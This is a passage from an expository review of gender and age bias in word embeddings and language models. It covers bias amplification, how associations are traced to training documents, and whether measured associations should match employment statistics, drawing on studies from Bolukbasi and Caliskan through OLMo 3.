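| nurse | 1.7 | −13.6 | −11.9 |
| businessman | −2.1 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| soldier | −4.1 | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| pilot | −6.3 | 6.6 | 0.3 |

They conclude that GPT-2's vectors amplify the associations in the training data, but that much of this amplification does not appear in the generated text. They suggest that the hidden amplification might remain dormant and affect the model's behaviour after fine-tuning.

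The first column is hard to interpret because Bommasani and Liang do not define the sign. In their other results, a positive number means a lean towards women. If the same holds here, the vectors for "pilot", "soldier" and "businessman" lean further towards men than the text does, and those for "dancer", "nurse" and "businesswoman" lean further towards women. But "carpenter", which has the largest change, moves towards women, against the stereotype. "Librarian" also moves towards women, which would weaken its association if the training text leans male, as Wikipedia does. If a positive sign instead means stronger bias, five associations became stronger and three weaker. Under either reading, the vectors amplified only some of the associations.

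Bommasani and Liang also used different methods to measure the text and the vectors. They measured the text with their program and the vectors with a probe trained on annotators' labels. The eight differences between vectors and text average 7.8 points in size. But on Wikipedia, the annotators and the program differed by an average of 14.7 points on the same text, so the choice of method could account for all of the apparent amplification. A probe with low confidence will also tend to predict the more common gender, which would look like amplification. A better test would compare the probe's predictions with annotators' labels for the same held-out passages.

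The last column is more trustworthy because it uses the program to measure both the training text and the generated text. By this measure, the generated text was slightly less biased on average. For example, "nurse" was 12 percentage points less female in the generated text, if positive numbers lean female. With only eight words and no published margins of error, this is modest evidence that GPT-2's output does not amplify gender associations, but it is stronger than the evidence that GPT-2's vectors do amplify them.

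### Amplification in predictions

It is easier to measure amplification in a classifier because its training labels and its predictions can both be counted. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied programs that label images with an activity or objects and with the gender of the person shown. For an activity o and gender g, they define

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

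where c counts images and the sum is over both genders. An association is amplified if it is above one half in the training data and even higher in the predictions for new images from the same distribution. In the training data, 66% of the people cooking were women, and in the predictions 84% were, an amplification of 18 percentage points.

Amplification averaged 5.0 points across 212 activities, although only 46% of them showed any. In another dataset, it averaged 3.6 points across 66 kinds of object. Stronger associations grew more. When one gender made up more than 70% of the training examples, amplification averaged 7.2 points for activities and 8.1 points for objects.

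Predictions can amplify an association even when the model's probabilities match the data. Suppose half the cooking images show the person's gender clearly, and the other half give no clue. The model labels the clear half correctly, so 66% of those predictions are "woman". It gives "woman" a probability of 66% for every image in the unclear half, so the most accurate guess there is always "woman". The share of women in the predictions is then (66% + 100%)/2 = 83%, close to the real model's figure, but the average probability is still 66%. Reporting both figures would help separate amplification by the model from amplification by the rule that turns probabilities into labels.

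Zhao and colleagues reduced amplification by adjusting the predictions as a group, so that the gender ratio for each activity or object stayed within 5 points of its ratio in the training data where possible. On new images, this cut average amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. The adjustment changes the labels the program outputs but not the underlying image features, so a probe would presumably find the same associations.

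### What makes amplification stronger

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) used artificial groups to study the causes of amplification. They divided images into two classes and inverted the colours of some, making inverted and normal images the two groups. They controlled how strongly group and class were associated by inverting more images of one class than of the other. If 80% of the inverted images belong to one class and the model predicts that class for 90% of them, it has amplified the association by 10 percentage points. They then varied the data and the model.

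| Condition | Effect on amplification |
|---|---|
| Strength of the association in the data | None when group and class are unrelated; generally grows with the association, then falls as the association becomes complete |
| Size of the model | Lowest at intermediate sizes |
| Amount of training data | Highest for intermediate amounts |
| Length of training | Strongest early on, then declines, with small increases later |
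| Overconfidence | Rises with amplification in large models, but the overall relation is weak |
| Ease of recognising the group | Amplification when the group is easier to recognise than the class; often the reverse when it is harder |

The last condition explains several of the others. Recognising inverted colours is much easier than recognising what an image shows, so the model relied on colour first. Early in training, it correctly classified images whose class was the usual one for their group, but did badly on the exceptions. As it learned to recognise the objects, it relied less on the group. Hall and colleagues tested this explanation by swapping the tasks, so that the model had to predict whether the colours were inverted while the object determined the group. The model then weakened the association early in training. A small model may amplify the association for a similar reason,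 as it has little capacity for anything but the easiest features.

The most accurate setting did not always have the least amplification. Amplification was lowest with almost three times the weight decay (a penalty for large weights) that gave the best accuracy.

Pronouns make gender easy to recognise in a biography, while the person's profession may be harder to identify. A classifier for professions might therefore amplify gender associations for the same reason the image models did. But Hall and colleagues tested only image classification with two classes and two artificial groups, so this still needs testing on text.

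Recent theoretical work uses the word "amplification" for something else. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, compare gaps in error between groups. They first train a separate model for each group and measure the difference between the two errors. Then they train one model on both groups together, measure the difference again, and divide:

amplification = (error gap with one shared model) / (error gap with separate models)

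If the separate models have errors of 4 and 6 on the two groups and the shared model has errors of 3 and 7, the gap grows from 2 to 4, so the ratio is 2. Any ratio above 1 is amplification. The theory gives exact formulas for ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty for large weights, as the numbers of examples, features and parameters grow together. It shows that a shared model can widen the gap even when the groups are equally large and no feature is misleadingly associated with either of them. Amplification can be especially large when the number of features is close to the number of examples and the model has many parameters.

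The two definitions can give different answers about the same model. Hall and colleagues found the most amplification early in training, whereas Subramonian and colleagues found a ratio close to 1 after short training. These findings are compatible because a model can exaggerate an association between group and class without widening the gap in error between the groups, and vice versa. Only the first definition concerns associations, so the theory cannot be used to predict whether an embedding will strengthen the link between "nurse" and women.

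### Prompts that differ from the training text

A generative model can appear to amplify an association because its prompts differ from its training text. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) describes this effect in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The generated images showed much more gender imbalance in occupations than the training images did, but the training captions often mentioned gender, while the prompts did not. The amplification shrank considerably when the researchers compared the generated images with training images whose captions resembled the prompts.

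Suppose 100 training images each show an engineer, and 30 of the engineers are women. Sixty captions state the person's gender, as in "a female engineer at work", and 26 of those images show women. The other 40 captions just say "engineer", and only 4 of those images show women. A model that perfectly learns how the captions relate to the images will show women in 10% of its images for the prompt "an engineer". This looks like strong amplification of the gender imbalance when compared with the 30% in all the training images, but it matches the 10% in images whose captions don't state a gender.

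The same problem can arise with language models. If a test uses the prompt "The nurse said that", the natural baseline is how often "she" and "he" follow these words in the training text, not how often "nurse" and "she" occur in the same document. The model's output and the baseline are then both probabilities, so no conversion is necessary. But exact matches may be rare. If "she" follows 70 times and "he" 30 times, the 95% confidence interval for the share of "she" is about 61% to 79%, so a model that gives "she" 75% is consistent with no amplification. Pooling similar phrases would narrow the interval.

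Such a test is possible only when the developers have published the training data, as they have for OLMo 2 and Pythia. Yahia and colleagues found that OLMo 2 1B's preferences correlate with word co-occurrence in its training data. This is good evidence that the model learned the associations from the data, but the correlation can't show whether the model amplified them.

The strength of an association in generated text also depends on how a program selects words from the model's probabilities. Pretraining teaches a language model to match the frequencies in its training text, so text sampled directly from its probabilities should contain associations of roughly the same strength. GPT-2's samples were produced this way, which may be why their associations were close to those in the training text. Many applications instead use a lower temperature, a setting that makes likely words even more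 likely. If the model gives "she" 66% and "he" 34%, a temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them, which raises "she" to 79%. Always choosing the likeliest word raises it to 100%. Both methods strengthen the association in the output without changing the model's vectors or probabilities.

### Tracing an association to documents

Knowing how strong an association is in the text doesn't reveal which documents it comes from. Brunet and colleagues define a document's contribution as the change in measured bias when one removes it and retrains the embedding:

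contribution of document d = B(embedding of the full corpus) − B(embedding without d)

They used WEAT's effect size for B, but other measures of bias would also work. Retraining once per document would take far too long, so they developed an approximation for GloVe. It assumes that removing a document doesn't change the context vectors or the constants. Each word vector wᵢ is then the solution to a separate least-squares problem, which makes it possible to estimate its new value with one step:

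wᵢ(new) ≈ wᵢ − Hᵢ⁻¹ (gᵢ(new) − gᵢ)

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss for word i, gᵢ(new) is the same gradient after subtracting the document's co-occurrence counts, and Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives. With 200 dimensions, Hᵢ is only 200 by 200. The calculation is needed only for words in both the document and the association test.

Brunet and colleagues checked the estimates by removing sets of documents and retraining. They used sets because a single document's effect is too small to distinguish from the random variation between training runs. The predicted and actual changes agreed closely, with r² of at least 0.985 in every setting. Removing documents also affected word2vec, a different embedding program. Its effect size for the association of science with men and the arts with women fell from 1.35 to 0.11 after the researchers removed the 10,000 *New York Times* articles that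 contributed most to that association, less than 1% of the corpus.

Most of the influential articles made sense. Those that strengthened the association included obituaries of male scientists and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, almost all of them men. Those that weakened it included interviews with female doctors and scientists, and an article about obstacles facing women in astronomy.

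Some of the most influential articles contained gender words and synonyms of the test's science or arts words, but none of those science or arts words themselves. An article about a man's work in a laboratory can move the vector for "he" closer to scientific contexts, and so closer to "physics", without mentioning physics. Removing such articles changes these second-order associations, which is direct evidence that the associations come from the text.

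It also explains why looking for documents with the most obvious co-occurrences works poorly. In a smaller experiment with Simple English Wikipedia, removing the ten documents that Brunet and colleagues identified reduced the effect size by 40%, while removing ten chosen by recomputing WEAT from PMI values reduced it by only 4%.

The results need not conflict with those of Chiang and colleagues, who deleted hundreds of thousands of sentences and found that most analogies still worked. Chiang and colleagues chose sentences by the words they contained, while Brunet and colleagues chose documents for their effect on one test. That test was also easy to influence because it averages over a few words, some of them rare. Many of the top articles were about astronomy or contained "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their lists. A few documents can noticeably move the vector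 of a rare word, and removing only 0.07% of the articles reversed the effect size. A high contribution therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an article is unusually sexist. To find out whether the articles affect the association between science and men more generally, one can remove them and repeat the test with other science words, preferably common ones.

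## Comparing associations with facts about the world

An embedding can accurately reflect the associations in its training text and still be wrong about the world. Most US librarians are women, but annotators who read Wikipedia passages about librarians associated them more often with men. An embedding of Wikipedia that associates "librarian" with men would therefore match the text, even though it misrepresents librarians in general. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* explains that most librarians discussed in Wikipedia held high-ranking posts, such as Librarian of Congress, which historically went mostly to men.

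An association can also match the facts and still be unsuitable for a particular use. Suppose 900 women and 100 men apply for nursing jobs, and 30% of each group are well qualified. Of the 300 well-qualified applicants, 270 are women, so linking good nurses with women is accurate. But a female applicant is no more likely to be well qualified than a male one. A program that ranks CVs by their similarity to "nurse", in an embedding with this association, could put unqualified women above qualified men. An employer needs to know how likely an applicant is to be a good nurse, but employment statistics give the share of nurses who are women.

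### Correlations with employment

Caliskan and colleagues compared their GloVe embedding of web text with 2015 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for 50 occupations. With female terms A and male terms B, they gave each occupation word w the score

s(w) = [ mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B ] / SD of cos(w, x) over A and B

WEFAT's score for a word is its WEAT score divided by the standard deviation of the word's cosine similarities with the attribute words. For occupations, the score had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of workers who are women. For first names that both women and men use, it had a correlation of 0.84 with the percentage of people with the name who are women. Caliskan and colleagues suggest that the correlation for names was lower because their data on names came from the 1990 census.

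Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, extended the comparison to a century of text. They averaged the vectors for a list of words for women and, separately, for a list of words for men, then measured how much closer each occupation's vector was to one average than to the other. In the Google News embedding, this score correlated with women's relative share of each occupation in 2015 (r² = 0.499, r ≈ 0.71). Occupations with equal numbers of women and men scored close to zero.

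The historical comparison used nine embeddings of American texts, one per decade from 1910 to 1990. The scores correlated with census figures in every decade, although r² was as low as 0.123. Occupations with equal numbers of women and men leaned male. The average male lean shrank from the 1950s to the 1990s, as women's share of the occupations grew. One regression line for all decades had an r² of 0.236, and letting the line shift between decades raised it only to 0.298. A given score therefore corresponded to a similar share of women throughout the century, but predicted that share only loosely.

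*Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini, 2018) compared the gender associations of 62 occupations in a GloVe embedding of Wikipedia and newswire text with official UK employment statistics. The correlation was 0.57, though the paper later gives it as 0.53. "Secretary" was among the occupations most associated with men in the embedding, perhaps because news agencies write more about secretaries of state than about office secretaries.

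These correlations depend on the choice of occupations as well as the embedding's accuracy, so they do not show which embedding is most accurate. Suppose an embedding's score for an occupation equals the percentage of women in it plus random noise with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the percentages have a standard deviation of 30 points, the correlation is 0.83. With a list of more gender-balanced occupations, where the standard deviation is 15 points, the correlation is 0.60.

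An embedding may also match employment because it reflects stereotypes, which tend to follow who does which job. Garg and colleagues compared the embedding's scores with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation is. The ratings explained 65.5% of the variation in the scores, while employment figures for the same occupations explained 45.2%. Occupations that leaned further towards women in the embedding than their workforces would predict usually did so in the ratings too (a correlation of 0.811). In a preprint with the same title, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) put both predictors into one regression, and only the ratings remained significant.

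The embedding therefore seems to match stereotypes more closely than actual employment. But crowd workers rated the occupation words directly, whereas the employment figures are for census categories that may not match how journalists use those words. The employment figures are also from 2015, while the news articles span several years. Both mismatches would weaken the correlation with employment but not the correlation with the ratings.

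### Testing the measures

Bommasani and Liang used employment data to compare measures of association. They scored 104 professions in a contemporary word2vec embedding and correlated the scores with 2010 census figures. They also averaged the scores for each decade of the 20th century and correlated the ten averages with labour statistics. The table gives rank correlations for gender. The cosine and distance measures are two versions of Garg and colleagues' measure, and the last row is Bommasani and Liang's own.

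| Measure | 104 professions, 2010 | Ten decades |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of cosines | 0.633 | 0.758 |
| Difference of distances | 0.553 | 0.127 |
| WEAT | 0.505 | 0.709 |
| RIPA | 0.065 | 0.261 |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | 0.047 | 0.261 |
| Normalised cosines | 0.420 | 0.830 |

The results for decades are weak evidence. With only ten points, a correlation of 0.3 in either direction could easily arise by chance, and any two quantities that rise over a century will correlate. The difference of distances scored only 0.127, although Garg and colleagues found that the same measure tracked women's employment closely over time in embeddings from the same project. The results for 104 professions are more informative, and the gap between 0.505 for WEAT and 0.065 for RIPA is unlikely to be due to chance.

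This is surprising because RIPA has the stronger theoretical justification, since it is directly linked to co-occurrence counts. The theory concerns the text and doesn't guarantee anything about employment. But WEAT did much better with the same vectors, so they must contain information related to employment.

RIPA's formula is unlikely to be the problem. Unlike WEAT, it factors in the length of the word's vector, but because lengths are positive, this cannot change a word's association from female to male. If the two measures used similar gender directions, their rankings should also be fairly similar.

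The direction is a more likely cause. Bommasani and Liang point out that the measures with high correlations all average vectors or scores, while those with low correlations use principal component analysis. The software may have subtracted the mean difference between the gender pairs before the analysis, which is a common mistake. The sign may also have been lost, since direct bias uses absolute values and can give "nurse" and "carpenter" the same score. Either problem could produce a correlation near zero.

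Other studies suggest that a projection can predict employment. When Sutton and colleagues removed the direction from "himself" to "herself", the correlation with UK employment fell to 0.178 and was no longer significant, so most of the relationship must have depended on that direction. *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (2020) also reports a strong correlation between projections onto a gender axis and women's share of professions. It would be worth testing RIPA again with one good pair, or with the average of several pair differences, before rejecting it.

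### Is employment a fair test?

Researchers differ on how far employment figures can validate a measure of text. *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* (2024) treats US figures for 143 occupations as ground truth for its method. Bommasani and Liang expect text measures to correlate significantly but not perfectly with employment figures, because biases in writing and in hiring may differ. Garg and colleagues regard the match with the census as a useful check, but note that census figures don't fully capture gender associations.

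A perfect measure of the associations in a text will differ from employment data wherever the text does. If the associations in a corpus correlate at 0.7 with employment, a perfect measure of them would score 0.7 on this test. A measure that correlates at 0.8 with those associations would score about 0.56, provided its errors are unrelated to employment. But a flawed measure could score more than 0.7 if its errors happened to bring its results closer to real employment patterns. The differences between 0.42 and 0.63 in the table are therefore poor evidence about which measure describes the text best.

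Employment data are more useful for detecting badly flawed measures. Bommasani and Liang also tested a 2019 measure by Manzini and colleagues, which correlated at −0.648 with employment over the ten decades. They traced the problem to the measure's formula, which in the simplest case adds a word's cosines with "man" and "woman" instead of subtracting one from the other. The sum reflects the word's combined closeness to both genders, so it can't show which one the word is closer to.

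To test how accurately a measure describes text, it is better to compare its results with the judgements of people who have read the text, or to check whether it recovers associations planted in an artificial corpus.

### Age and gender

Psychologists disagree about whether common stereotypes are accurate, partly because it is often unclear what the truth is or how to measure it. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) chose age because it can be checked objectively. US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. But in about 1.4 million online images and videos from sites such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, the women were consistently younger than the men.

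The census data did not give age by gender for individual occupations, so Guilbeault and colleagues compared whole industries. In sales, production and services, women were older than men in every census year the researchers examined, but in Google's images the men were older.

The women pictured in the IMDb data were on average 6.5 years younger than the men, and these were the celebrities' real ages. The error comes from treating famous people as representative of everyone else, as with the librarians in Wikipedia.

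Guilbeault and colleagues found the same pattern in nine language models. In GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, they scored 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chief of staff", on a scale from female to male and another from young to old. The two scores correlated at 0.87. If vectors are spread evenly in every direction, the correlation between projections onto two directions equals the cosine of the angle between them, whatever the categories are. The result may therefore mostly show that the model's directions for "male" and "old" overlap. That overlap is still an association between gender and age, but the 3,495 categories are not separate pieces of evidence for it.

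They also asked GPT-4o mini to write 34,560 CVs for 54 occupations, using women's and men's names matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. On average, the women in these CVs were 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. The model then scored the CVs from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher. Young women scored higher than young men, but each additional year of age raised men's scores by 0.04 points more than women's. Over 30 years, that amounts to 1.2 points, which could matter when many candidates have similar scores.

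Scoring experienced applicants higher may be reasonable, since experience is relevant to most jobs. But the model had generated the experience in these CVs, and gave women less of it. Real applicants would supply their own work history, so the test is clearer evidence of a false assumption in how the model writes CVs than of unfairness in how it judges real ones.

### OLMo 3 and the US workforce

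Other models overrepresent women among workers. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, tested OLMo 3 7B, an open model with a published version from each stage of training. They prompted it to write 9,600 short narratives about people in 15 occupations, giving each person's occupation and education but not their gender. They then used a second model to classify each person's gender from names, pronouns and other cues, and compared the results with US labour figures for 2025.

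The model's characters were women more often than actual workers in the same occupations, except in the most male-dominated occupations. The gap grew with each stage of training after pretraining. Compared with the pretrained model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after fine-tuning on example answers, 2.77 times as high after training on preferences between answers, and 3.14 times as high after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise a 50% share of women to 76%, but a 5% share only to 14%.

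The occupational stereotypes remained. Across all stages, the odds of a female character were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist. A model can therefore rank occupations correctly and still overrepresent women in most of them. If it added exactly 20 percentage points to women's share of every occupation, its shares would still correlate perfectly with the employment shares. Researchers have to compare the shares themselves to detect this kind of error.

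Gadhia and colleagues couldn't use the fine-tuning data to explain the shift. In that data, words for women were only 7.7% more frequent than words for men, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men. The pretrained model can't follow instructions, so the researchers worded its prompt differently, which may account for part of the first increase. They also chose the occupations partly based on earlier tests of this model, which could exaggerate the lean towards women. But the pretrained model gave a higher proportion of women than the labour figures did for nearly all of the 84 occupations they had considered.

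### What makes an association valid

Gadhia and colleagues use the labour figures as a reference point and do not think models should necessarily match them. Whether a model should match them depends on what counts as a valid association, and researchers apply different standards. One example is the association of "nurse" with female, for which Ethayarajh and colleagues measured a RIPA of −1.047 in a skip-gram embedding of Wikipedia (negative values are female).

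One standard for judging a word's gender association is the word's definition. Bolukbasi and colleagues, and later Ethayarajh and colleagues, accept gender associations in words that are gendered by definition and object to stereotyped ones. By this standard, "nurse" should score zero, while −0.826 for "queen" is legitimate. Applying the standard requires a list of words that are gendered by definition, which is hard to compile automatically. Bolukbasi and colleagues used a classifier to extend their list, and according to Ethayarajh and colleagues, the extended list included "wolf cub" but not "godfather".

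Others compare associations with statistics. Caliskan and colleagues call an association "veridical" if it reflects the actual distribution of gender among occupations or names, and Guilbeault and colleagues use the census as ground truth for age. Since most nurses are women, the negative sign for "nurse" is accurate, but its size is harder to judge. If we assume, as in the earlier example, that RIPA is one third of the log ratio, −1.047 means that "nurse" is 23 times as likely near "woman" as near "man". If nine in ten nurses are women, a text that described the workforce accurately and mentioned women and men equally often would have a ratio of about 9 to 1. The value from Wikipedia's own counts, −0.190, corresponds to a ratio of only 1.8 to 1. On these assumptions, Wikipedia understates the share of nurses who are women, and the embedding overstates it.

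A third view is that occupations should be equally associated with women and men. Sutton and colleagues treat movement towards equality as a reduction in bias. Under this standard, "nurse" should also score zero, and "queen" would count as biased too if the standard were applied strictly. Equal association can conflict with accuracy. When they removed the gender direction, the occupations' associations became more equal, but the embedding lost most of its correlation with UK employment. A score of −0.059 for "doctor" is close to equality, but has the wrong sign for a country where most doctors are men.

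Bommasani and Liang don't choose between these standards, but ask researchers to state which reference they use.

The appropriate standard can also depend on the intended use. Caliskan and colleagues distinguish stereotyped associations from prejudiced actions based on them. They warn that software for screening CVs could turn such associations into prejudiced decisions, and recommend specifying what behaviour is acceptable. A historian studying how Wikipedia portrays nurses would want to keep the value of −1.047, or at least the part that comes from the text. An economist could use it to estimate women's share of nursing only after calibrating it against occupations where that share is known. An employer ranking applicants for a nursing job should not use it, because using it would favour women over equally qualified men even if it matched the workforce exactly.
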